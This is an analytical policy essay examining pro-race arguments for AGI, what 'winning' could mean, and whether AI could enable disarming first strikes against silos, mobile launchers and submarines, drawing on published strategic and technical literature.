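# Routes to decisive advantage in arguments for racing to AGI

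## What AGI is supposed to give the state that builds it first

Arguments for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) rest on the prediction that the first state to build it will dominate all the others. If that is right, a country that cares about its independence has to build AGI before its rivals do. Most prominent versions of the argument are American and treat China as the rival. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in *Situational Awareness*, a long online essay series. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a government programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Donald Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as part of the narrative they argue against.

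### AGI, superintelligence and the step between them

AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some writers set a higher bar, including Rendall and colleagues, who require it to match the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

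Pro-race texts call for a race to AGI, but nearly all the powers they promise would come from superintelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which made the Manhattan Project proposal, conflates the two. Its *2024 Report to Congress* defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains, then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

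AGI is supposed to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do the next round of work faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, gives the example of a laboratory with one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Making 10,000 copies of it would nominally provide the labour of a million researchers. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could also improve the quality of AI chips and the capacity to manufacture them.

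People disagree about how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Forecasts for AGI have since moved earlier, and many people now expect it within a decade. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

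The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Not everyone who talks of winning the race means that much. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the label "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence gets such an advantage. In this doctrine, AI takes over AI research, so even a small lead grows. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, and uses the weapons, or the threat of them, to shut down every rival programme. This assumes that the leader keeps control of its superintelligence. People who expect humans to lose control of it don't expect any state to win.

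### How nuclear deterrence works

The United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, so a claim that one of them could dominate the others is also a claim about nuclear deterrence.

Deterrence works when a state holds back from attacking because it expects the victim to retaliate with more damage than the attack is worth. In nuclear strategy, the first strike opens the exchange, and the second strike is the victim's retaliation with its surviving weapons. An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation will target the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, which strategists call counterforce. If counterforce cannot destroy enough of those weapons to prevent unacceptable damage in return, the victim has a secure second strike.

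Strategists have never agreed on how much damage is unacceptable. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, eventually set the threshold at the loss of a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Others thought the loss of a few cities would be enough. The lower the threshold, the closer to perfect a first strike has to be. An attacker that destroyed 95 per cent of a 500-warhead arsenal would still face 25 warheads, each of which could wreck the centre of a large city.

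States make that near-perfection hard to reach by spreading their weapons over launchers with different weaknesses:

- **Silos** are hardened underground shafts, usually with one missile each. An enemy knows where they are, but needs a nearly direct nuclear hit on every one.
- **Mobile launchers** are heavy trucks that carry a missile out of its garrison and scatter along roads or into forests. A blast some distance away can wreck the truck, but the enemy has to find it first.
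- **Submarines** patrol the deep ocean for weeks or months and are the hardest of all to find. One American boat carries about 20 missiles, most of them with several warheads.

Bombers carry nuclear weapons too, but they are easy targets on the ground and play little part in the argument about AI.

A state can also launch its silo missiles before an enemy's warheads reach them, a policy called launch on warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars later confirm it, and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which gives a leader time to order the launch. An attacker therefore cannot count on destroying the silo missiles, even if it knows where they are. The danger is that a state could launch in response to a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav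 Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false.

Launch on warning, like most other retaliation, depends on a nuclear command system, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders order a launch. The Soviet Union worried enough about losing that system to build a partly automatic back-up, called "dead hand", which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for handing launch decisions to machines.

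When two states both have a secure second strike, neither can destroy the other without being destroyed itself. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. It has limited what great powers try to force on each other, though they still spy on each other and fight through proxies. None has tried to impose surrender or disarmament on another that could reliably retaliate. NATO stayed out when Soviet tanks ended the Prague Spring in 1968, and since 2022 it has armed Ukraine without sending its own forces to fight Russia. To end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Moscow took its missiles out of Cuba, while Washington promised not to invade the island and quietly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

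People have considered preventive attacks on rivals that could not yet retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A technology that took away a rival's existing ability to strike back would make such attacks an option again, and the boldest pro-race claims are about such a technology.

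### What the race writers claim

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest set of claims, beginning with research. He pictures superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, who would make a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade once they turned to weapons. He thinks a lead of a few years, perhaps only months, would create a military gap like the one between the US-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

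Aschenbrenner says the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Better sensors and analysis could locate mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines, find the nuclear forces and sabotage them. Any missiles still launched would face improved defences, with robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each one. Superhuman hacking could shut down an entire military, possibly before the leading state had put its superintelligence to wide use, and drone swarms could threaten every opposing official with instant death. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction there will be, and he introduces the nuclear claim with "it seems likely", but one paragraph later he calls it "simply no contest".

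He claims that automated labour will set off an industrial explosion. Once robots can do physical work, growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and within at most a decade the leader's GDP would "trounce" that of the countries behind. An economy that grows 30 per cent a year is almost fourteen times larger after ten years, while one that grows 3 per cent a year is about a third larger. His missile defence depends on this growth forecast, because the same industrial expansion would produce its thousands of interceptors.

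He also thinks being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind", and for that reason he calls the hope for a safety treaty between equals fanciful. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States was going to win. The United States would offer non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for a non-proliferation regime.

Others in the industry have also suggested that an early lead could be permanent. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage". They also cite a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

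Hendrycks and colleagues describe much the same capabilities, which they call "superweapons", and sort them by their effect on deterrence. Weapons that give a state "subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent still worked. Examples include an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance. It might come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, or an anti-missile system that eliminates the enemy's ability to strike back. They also describe a "fog of war machine" that would confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions. They expect AI chips to become the currency of national power, since a country with more chips can run more AI workers.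 If AI automates AI research fast enough, they write, a first-mover advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

From this they conclude that no state should try for the monopoly. Satellites would easily spot a giant government AI project, rivals could attack it, and China would not wait for it to succeed before responding. They favour a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power threatens to sabotage any AI project the other uses to seek dominance. They also judge that a state that ran automated AI research as fast as it could would probably lose control of it.

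Their main example of the monopoly strategy is the USCC, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first of the ten key recommendations in its 2024 report is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The programme would give multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would come with the "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of suppliers' queues. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

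The recommendation does not explain what AGI would do to China, or how. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the plan as a desert compound with strategic monopoly as its stated goal, but neither appears in the recommendation. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, gave a general reason in Tong's Reuters report on the proposal, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

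The USCC's emphasis has since shifted. In February 2025 two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still discussing the AGI proposal with Axios (2025). That November, USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) included no AGI programme among its nine public key recommendations; a tenth, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified. The report instead used first-mover language about quantum computing. The commissioners wrote that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" will gain a "likely persistent" advantage in intelligence and targeting.

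USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working-group paper, keeps the 2024 definition of AGI but warns that China could build AI advantages from factory data even if controls on training chips succeed. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology from chips to model weights. Aschenbrenner's 2024 text is still a standard reference for the strong claim. Rendall and colleagues cited it in October 2026 for the view that reaching superintelligence first could let a state take over the world.

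### Five routes to dominance

The claims describe five routes to decisive advantage, except for the USCC's recommendation, which doesn't explain how AGI would provide one. Counterforce, missile defence and paralysis of the command system are disarming routes, which remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Economic outgrowth and technological lock-in are non-disarming routes, because a rival that can no longer catch up in output or AI still has its missiles.

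| Route | Claimed mechanism | Who asserts it | Removes the rival's ability to retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterforce | Sensors and AI analysis find submarines and mobile launchers; drones or other weapons destroy them | Aschenbrenner; Hendrycks and colleagues as a possibility | Yes, before launch |
| Missile defence | Better tracking and mass-produced interceptors stop the missiles that survive | Aschenbrenner; Hendrycks and colleagues as a possibility | Yes, in flight |
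| Paralysis of the command system | Hacking shuts down militaries, drones kill leaders, deception blinds decision-makers | Aschenbrenner; Hendrycks and colleagues for deception | Yes, if launch orders cannot get through |
| Economic outgrowth | Automated labour brings growth of tens of per cent a year and overwhelming industrial output | Aschenbrenner; Hendrycks and colleagues in a milder form | No |
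| Technological lock-in | AI improves AI, so the leader's advantage lasts or widens | Aschenbrenner; Hendrycks and colleagues as a possibility; Amodei, in Amadori and colleagues; USCC on quantum and AI | No |

Claims about cyberattack are the hardest to classify. Aschenbrenner describes hacking that shuts down militaries, and separately mentions "remotely deactivating all the nukes", but only as an example of a new paradigm. The infrastructure cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues describe leaves the victim's deterrent intact by definition, so it is not a disarming weapon.

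Some claims fit none of the rows. Aschenbrenner expects advanced bioweapons that could single out ethnic groups, but killing a rival's population would not stop its submarines from firing. He also expects inventions nobody can yet imagine, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave room for "unknown unknowns". Neither text gives a mechanism for these, so the claims can't be checked.

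## What "winning" the AGI race can mean

The five routes lead to different outcomes. A state that had destroyed its rivals' nuclear weapons could give them orders, while one whose economy had only outgrown theirs would be rich and influential, but its rivals could still destroy its cities. Writers call both outcomes winning, and the case for racing depends on which one they mean. If coming second means taking orders from the winner for good, a government could justify almost any gamble to come first. If it means having fewer allies and less say over world trade, the government has to weigh racing against other goals, such as avoiding a war. A country that only wants to be safe from domination might not need to come first.

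What people think winning would bring also affects what they recommend. RAND, a non-profit American research institute, runs exercises in which participants role-play the response to a fictional AGI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response.

### Four outcomes

The most complete way to win is to gain a monopoly, in which no rival has comparable AI and none can resist the state that has it. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is a monopoly, since it has to be sufficient for complete world domination. A rival that can still retaliate with unacceptable nuclear damage can refuse to surrender, so the winner has to disarm it. The only alternative would be to manipulate the rival's leaders so well that they never used their weapons. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear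 Counterforce Strike?*, writes that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

A veto is the power to stop other states from building comparable AI. The rival keeps its government and its missiles but gives up advanced AI. The winner has to persuade the rival's leaders, by threats or a bargain, that the technology isn't worth a war. Sabotage might delay a rival's programme without its consent, but a determined rival could rebuild, and the attacks might start a war. They would also have to be very large. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country in the race could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

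Under hegemony, the winner sets the rules that most countries follow on trade, technology and security, while its rivals survive and keep their arsenals. The winner has to outgrow its rivals so that they can't offer other countries a better deal, though growth alone may not be enough. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if China became the hegemon, the United States would find it much harder to use military force around the world, and China could expect to win proxy wars. The United States couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. Countries without nuclear weapons would be far more exposed, and some of them might see little difference between a hegemon and a monopolist.

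The weakest sense of winning is security, meaning that no rival can dominate the state. Several states can have this at the same time, so "winning" is a loose term for it, and the United States, China and Russia arguably all have it now. A state keeps it by protecting its second-strike capability and making sure AI-enabled attacks can't paralyse it. It only has to match its rivals well enough to do that, and good defences might make up for a weaker AI programme.

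A quick way to tell what a writer means by "winning" is to assume that all the writer's claims about the technology are true, then ask what the loser could still refuse to do.

| Outcome | What the winner can do | What must be true of a nuclear-armed rival | What the winner has to do | What the rival can still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Give orders to any state | It cannot retaliate with unacceptable damage | Disarm it | Nothing |
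| Veto | Stop others from building comparable AI | It would rather give up advanced AI than fight for it | Persuade it, or disarm it if persuasion fails | Everything except limits on its AI |
| Hegemony | Set rules that most countries follow | It is too weak to offer other countries an alternative, though its arsenal survives | Outgrow it | Invasion, disarmament or a change of government |
| Mere security | Refuse orders from anyone | It cannot disarm or paralyse the winner | Match it, at least in defence | Everything |

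### Which victory each writer has in mind

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish the outcomes more clearly than most. Their "strategic monopoly" upends the nuclear balance, so it belongs in the top row. Their "subnuclear dominance" is harder to place because the rival's nuclear deterrent still works. A state that could wreck another country's infrastructure with a cyberweapon would have a powerful threat, but the victim might respond with nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review kept open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure. Subnuclear dominance is therefore closest to hegemony, though the hegemon would be more frightening. In the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer, each power could stop the others from winning by sabotaging their AI projects.

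In one of the four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the US government races to build advanced AI and takes unilateral control of its development worldwide. This scenario, called the US National Project, draws on stories told by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development. They list "converting its AI capabilities advantage into a decisive advantage over other actors" as a separate requirement for the project, alongside building the AI and keeping the lead. Many pro-race arguments treat this conversion as automatic. Barnett and Scher rate the project's risks of war and of losing control of AI as high.

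Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility of a monopoly, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. The argument assumes that developers can make AI do what they intend, so the project would control its AGI. A large enough intelligence explosion would then turn that AGI into superintelligence before anyone else caught up. Forethought suggests that the project might then automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise its own army, "bloodlessly disarm all other military powers" and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

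Those powers belong to different rows. Automating the economy would bring hegemony, stopping other projects would be a veto, and only disarmament would bring a monopoly over a nuclear-armed state. Forethought doesn't explain how the project would disarm anyone and calls the whole list speculative. It also says that other countries might keep the balance of power by threatening to go to war or withhold essential chipmaking components unless the leader gave them access to the model weights (the numbers that store what an AI has learned). Those threats work only while the countries making them still have weapons or something the leader needs. The prediction therefore depends on the project disarming its rivals before they act.

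A monopolist wouldn't have to use its power. Forethought notes that the project could choose to give it back, and recommends giving outsiders "credible reassurances" that nobody will violate their sovereignty. That may be good advice before the project succeeds, but it is hard to see what would make the promise credible afterwards, since nobody could punish the project for breaking it.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded, wants hegemony. Its undated report *What Does Winning Look Like?* defines success as a world in which democracies are the most prosperous countries, their supply chains are secure, and their innovations offset adversaries' spending on weapons and so deter attacks. States that try to weaken the democratic order are "decisively contained". This implies that rivals still have their weapons, since a country that had lost the ability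 to fight would not need to be deterred or contained.

SCSP also pictures defeat as hegemony, in this case by China. China would dominate the economy of the future, its technology would spread around the world, and the American military would lose its technological edge. The United States would be much worse off, but it would still govern itself. SCSP thinks a country can recover from losing a technology race. It says America has lost several, including those in 5G, electric vehicle batteries, hypersonic missiles and commercial drones, but that these losses have not necessarily made it a permanent follower.

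Some researchers at RAND set the goal lower still. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think it is dangerous for states to race in the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop counters to its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, so that it avoids disaster whatever course AGI takes. The strategy takes inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry, and they say it isn't meant for winning or for slowing AI down. Similarly, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, hope for a global security architecture that keeps enough stability among competing actors. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, keeps the language of winning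 but makes resilience and risk management central to it.

All of these are versions of mere security. They rely on defenders being able to keep up. If a rival could invent a way to disarm the United States and use it within weeks, a resilient AI industry wouldn't help much.

President Trump's slogan could mean any of the four. He posted it in September 2026 while rejecting calls to slow AI development, and he didn't say what the winner of AI wins. *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that he also said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president". *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) presents his message as being about American leadership and free-market progress. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the United States is "leading China, and all others", which describes a lead and is compatible with hegemony.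 But the slogan works best as an argument against slowing down if the prize is monopoly, because a country that wanted only security could accept a slowdown that also bound its rivals.

### From "must prevail" to "complete dominance"

Words like "decisive" and "dominance" fit several of these outcomes, so a writer can easily give evidence for hegemony or security and then conclude monopoly. Aschenbrenner does this in "The Free World Must Prevail," the chapter on China in *Situational Awareness*, and then tries to justify it.

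He first writes that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Survival requires only security, meaning that nobody can dominate the free world. Soon afterwards he claims that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

Aschenbrenner's first evidence for this is the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the US-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He puts the gap in military technology at 20 to 30 years. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and even so the coalition didn't get complete dominance. It drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and stopped, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The war is good evidence that better technology wins battles, but poor evidence about fighting a country that can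 respond to defeat with a nuclear strike.

Aschenbrenner recognizes the gap and addresses it with a separate claim about disarming a nuclear rival. If that claim is true, his argument leads to monopoly. Without it, the robot factories and enormous GDP lead only to hegemony.

The deal he would offer China once it had lost the race falls short of complete dominance. China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for non-interference, which amounts to a veto by persuasion. He means the deal partly to head off "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, so he must expect China still to be capable of them. He thinks China would agree because its leaders would know they had lost, but they would have much less reason to sign if they believed their submarines were safe. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, but the Soviet Union, America's main rival, helped negotiate that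 treaty and kept its arsenal.

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for a reason that doesn't require the United States to dominate anyone. He argues that a country two years ahead can spend six months checking that its AI is safe, while a country two months ahead would be too afraid to stop. This is a serious argument for a lead, but the fear comes from the belief that coming second would be fatal. If both governments thought they could survive coming second, a two-month lead would be a much weaker reason to skip the checks.

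The same slip is easy to catch in other texts, which often say why coming second would be intolerable without giving evidence that a nuclear-armed loser would have to obey the winner. Forecasts of GDP, counts of AI chips and comparisons of conventional armies are evidence that one country will be stronger than another, but countries with secure nuclear arsenals have lived alongside stronger ones for decades. Whether the writer mentions submarines is a good indicator of whether the text makes this slip. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who discussed AI and deterrence on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, say that if AI undermines nuclear deterrence, it could make one state unrivalled in its ability to coerce and dominate others. They think whether this happens will shape both the risks and the stakes of the competition.

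Critics of racing can make the opposite mistake of concluding that the race doesn't matter because monopoly is impossible. Goldstein and Salib say that the winner won't "rule the world" if deterrence holds, but they still expect it to pick proxy fights with impunity. If China won, Taiwan or the Philippines could be in danger even if China couldn't invade California.

### Fearing a monopoly without wanting one

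Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that a government with no wish to dominate anyone may still fear that a rival will dominate it. Security requires that no rival gets a monopoly, so if a monopoly is possible, even a country with modest aims has to care who gets there first. Aschenbrenner makes a version of this point. He says that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends and that it might behave responsibly with superintelligence, but he doesn't want to depend on that.

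The fear can drive behaviour on both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues predict attacks on AI projects, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* attributes to great powers' fear for their own survival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result with a game-theoretic model in which cooperation gives the highest growth but the two sides sabotage each other anyway. When Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that doesn't do what its makers intend, both sides could have a reason to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

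The reply shows that a country should take a possible monopoly seriously, but not that it should race. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival will be able to disarm it. Reducing that risk is worth a great deal of money, but racing is a good way to do it only if it lowers the 5 per cent by more than it adds to the chances of war and of losing control of the AI. The government could also harden its nuclear forces, as it would under a strategy like Frelinger and Mueller's, or negotiate limits that apply to both sides. It could threaten to sabotage the rival's project too, although the RAND critic of that idea doubts that such threats are credible, and adds that a side that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

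Chinese leaders can apply the same reasoning to an American project, and they have read American documents that promise complete dominance. Aschenbrenner expects everyone behind to have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters in the short period before the leader pulls away for good. Other states will find it hard to tell whether a country is racing out of fear or a desire to rule.

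How much a country should fear coming second depends on whether AI could neutralize a nuclear arsenal. If AI couldn't, a nuclear-armed country that came second might lose markets, allies and influence, but it could still refuse to surrender.

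## Destroying a rival's nuclear arsenal before it can be used

American planners have thought about disarming a nuclear rival for almost as long as they have had one. In the 1950s, before the Soviet Union had many weapons that could reach the United States, they may briefly have been able to do it. In 1983, a secret government study suggested that, under generous assumptions, the new, highly accurate MX missile could destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Pimpale, who recounts both episodes, describes the planners' goal as nuclear primacy, the strategists' term for the ability to destroy another state's arsenal without suffering devastating retaliation. No president ever risked a strike on the assumption that the United States had it, but Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would make such a strike safe.

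### Everything has to work at once

In June 2026 Pimpale published a shorter version of the case, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. It says an attacker has to find and destroy the rival's submarines and mobile launchers and hit its silos, all before the rival can launch on warning. Pimpale adds that the attacker also needs leaders who are willing to use nuclear weapons first and a missile defence that can stop whatever survives.

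Destroying a rival's arsenal is much easier in peacetime, when leaders have the least reason to attempt it. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. An attacker that strikes without warning therefore knows where nearly all the weapons are, apart from those on a handful of submarines. Once a crisis begins, the launchers disperse and more submarines go to sea.

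Destroying a large arsenal would take many warheads, even in a surprise attack on forces at low alert. Pimpale reports that in 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated the United States would need 2,890 warheads to hit 799 Russian targets in such an attack. The number is high because a hardened target needs several warheads. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. More accurate missiles would reduce the number needed, but other arsenals have grown. The Pentagon estimates that China's grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and it forecasts 1,000 by 2030.

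A state that wanted to dominate all others would have to disarm every nuclear rival, and those rivals protect their weapons in different ways. Russia and China have silos, submarines and mobile launchers. The United States has no mobile launchers, partly because voters would object to nuclear missiles on the highway, and Britain has only submarines. If China attacked the United States, it would also have to worry that Britain and France would honour the NATO treaty.

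### Silos and launch on warning

Silos are the part of a nuclear arsenal that attackers have come closest to being able to destroy. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that better accuracy and better sensors were undermining hardening and concealment, the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons. Their summary of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, says that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today, because missile guidance has improved and submarines can determine their own position more precisely.

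If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo, an attacker that sent one warhead to each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact. Sending two to each would leave about two, if one miss doesn't make the next more likely. Accuracy therefore makes it possible to destroy a large silo force, but only for a state that can spare several hundred warheads.

The published replies mostly accept the accuracy claim but dispute what follows from it. In a 2018 exchange of letters in a newsletter of the American Physical Society, Carr and MacDonald, two researchers at MIT, called the technical point credible but its strategic importance limited. They argued that only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos, and that everyone had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. Their argument is a little weaker now that China has built some 300 new silos.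 Lieber and Press answered that many states also rely on hardened shelters for aircraft and mobile missiles, and on bunkers for warheads and commanders.

A silo missile can still escape by launch on warning, but leaders have to decide, send the order and get the missile clear within the half hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. A submarine close to the coast can fire on a low, flat path and hit inland targets in about ten minutes, and Lieber and Press thought Russian leaders would need at least fifteen to take in the warning and respond. None of this requires advanced AI, and Pimpale calls beating launch on warning the least AI-dependent part of the scheme, though AI-enabled hacking might delay the response further.

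Governments may also choose to wait for confirmation of an attack before launching. In 1981 President Reagan signed a directive stating that the United States would not rely on launching irrevocably on warning, and in 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm actual detonations first. False alarms make this caution understandable. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from telephoning President Carter about hundreds of incoming missiles when he learned that the warning was false.

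Russia and China seem to be moving toward launching their weapons before an incoming attack lands. In 2024 President Putin announced a policy that allows nuclear use on reliable information about a massive launch, and a Chinese military document says China could fire back before enemy warheads land. An attacker can't be sure that a government would hesitate to do this. If a rival believed that someone was building a disarming force, it would have good reason to hesitate less, which would make a successful strike less likely and an accidental war more likely.

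### Keeping track of a truck

A mobile launcher can drive away while an attacking missile is in flight. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 310 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the area is four times as large. Roads and terrain limit where the launcher can go, but an attacker must still either track it almost continuously or bombard a large area.

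During the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Sensors have improved a great deal since then. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare the French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which cost $200 million each and showed objects 10 metres across, with Planet's current SkySat satellites, which cost less than $5 million each and show detail of half a metre. Launching a kilogram into orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

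Cheap satellites can't yet track mobile launchers continuously. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a given spot about six times a day, and the company wants to raise that to 30. Even then, the average gap between photographs would be 48 minutes, long enough for a launcher to drive almost 50 kilometres. Clouds also block their view. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, so most plans for tracking launchers depend on them.

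The most obvious use of AI is to analyze the images and intercepted signals that intelligence agencies collect, which already exceed what their analysts can go through. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy makes the case for AI in this role before arguing against it. He points out that states have plenty of pictures of mobile missile launchers to train on, because China parades them through Beijing. If AI shrank the search area, fewer warheads would be needed to cover it. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, concludes that the United States and others have a growing ability to attack nuclear forces "even though they are mobile".

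The most detailed public work on radar tracking reaches a less favourable conclusion. For his doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald (2021), one of the two letter writers, simulated how often constellations of radar satellites would detect a moving launcher. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position and how many warheads it would need to cover that uncertainty. He found that tracking was possible with 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. But he also found that the defender could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and he thought such satellites were unlikely to meaningfully threaten mobile missiles.

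Some of these countermeasures are simple, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys, hiding in tunnels or moving when no satellite is overhead. Driving faster also helps, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area to search. In a crisis the defender could shoot down satellites to open a gap in coverage, though that would be provocative. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that scholars underestimate how hard launchers are to track because they implicitly assume that crews will operate them badly.

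Chinese researchers have long asked whether the United States could track their country's mobile missiles. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar constellation could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles if China took simple countermeasures. He was not entirely reassured, because the United States had so many warheads that some DF-31s might not survive a nuclear attack anyway. A large enough arsenal can make up for poor tracking by hitting more places, but this takes more warheads as China's force grows.

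Lieber and Press accept that countermeasures exist, but in their reply to the letters they say that mobile missile crews have a much harder job than they did a few decades ago, when a rival had few ways to watch large areas deep inside their country. Crews now have to time their moves around radar satellites and look out for ground sensors. Lieber and Press also expect rich countries to manage this better than poor ones. That seems right, and it makes North Korea's arsenal a better candidate for disarmament than China's, but disarming North Korea is not what a race between superpowers is about.

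### Submarines

Submarines are the part of an arsenal most likely to defeat a first strike on their own. Winter-Levy says each one could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a strike that missed even one would probably not achieve a meaningful victory.

The sea makes submarines hard to find. Seawater is nearly opaque to radio waves, so radar can't detect them underwater. Sound travels farther, but only at low frequencies, and the ocean bends it while noise from waves and shipping masks it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes run into each other, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

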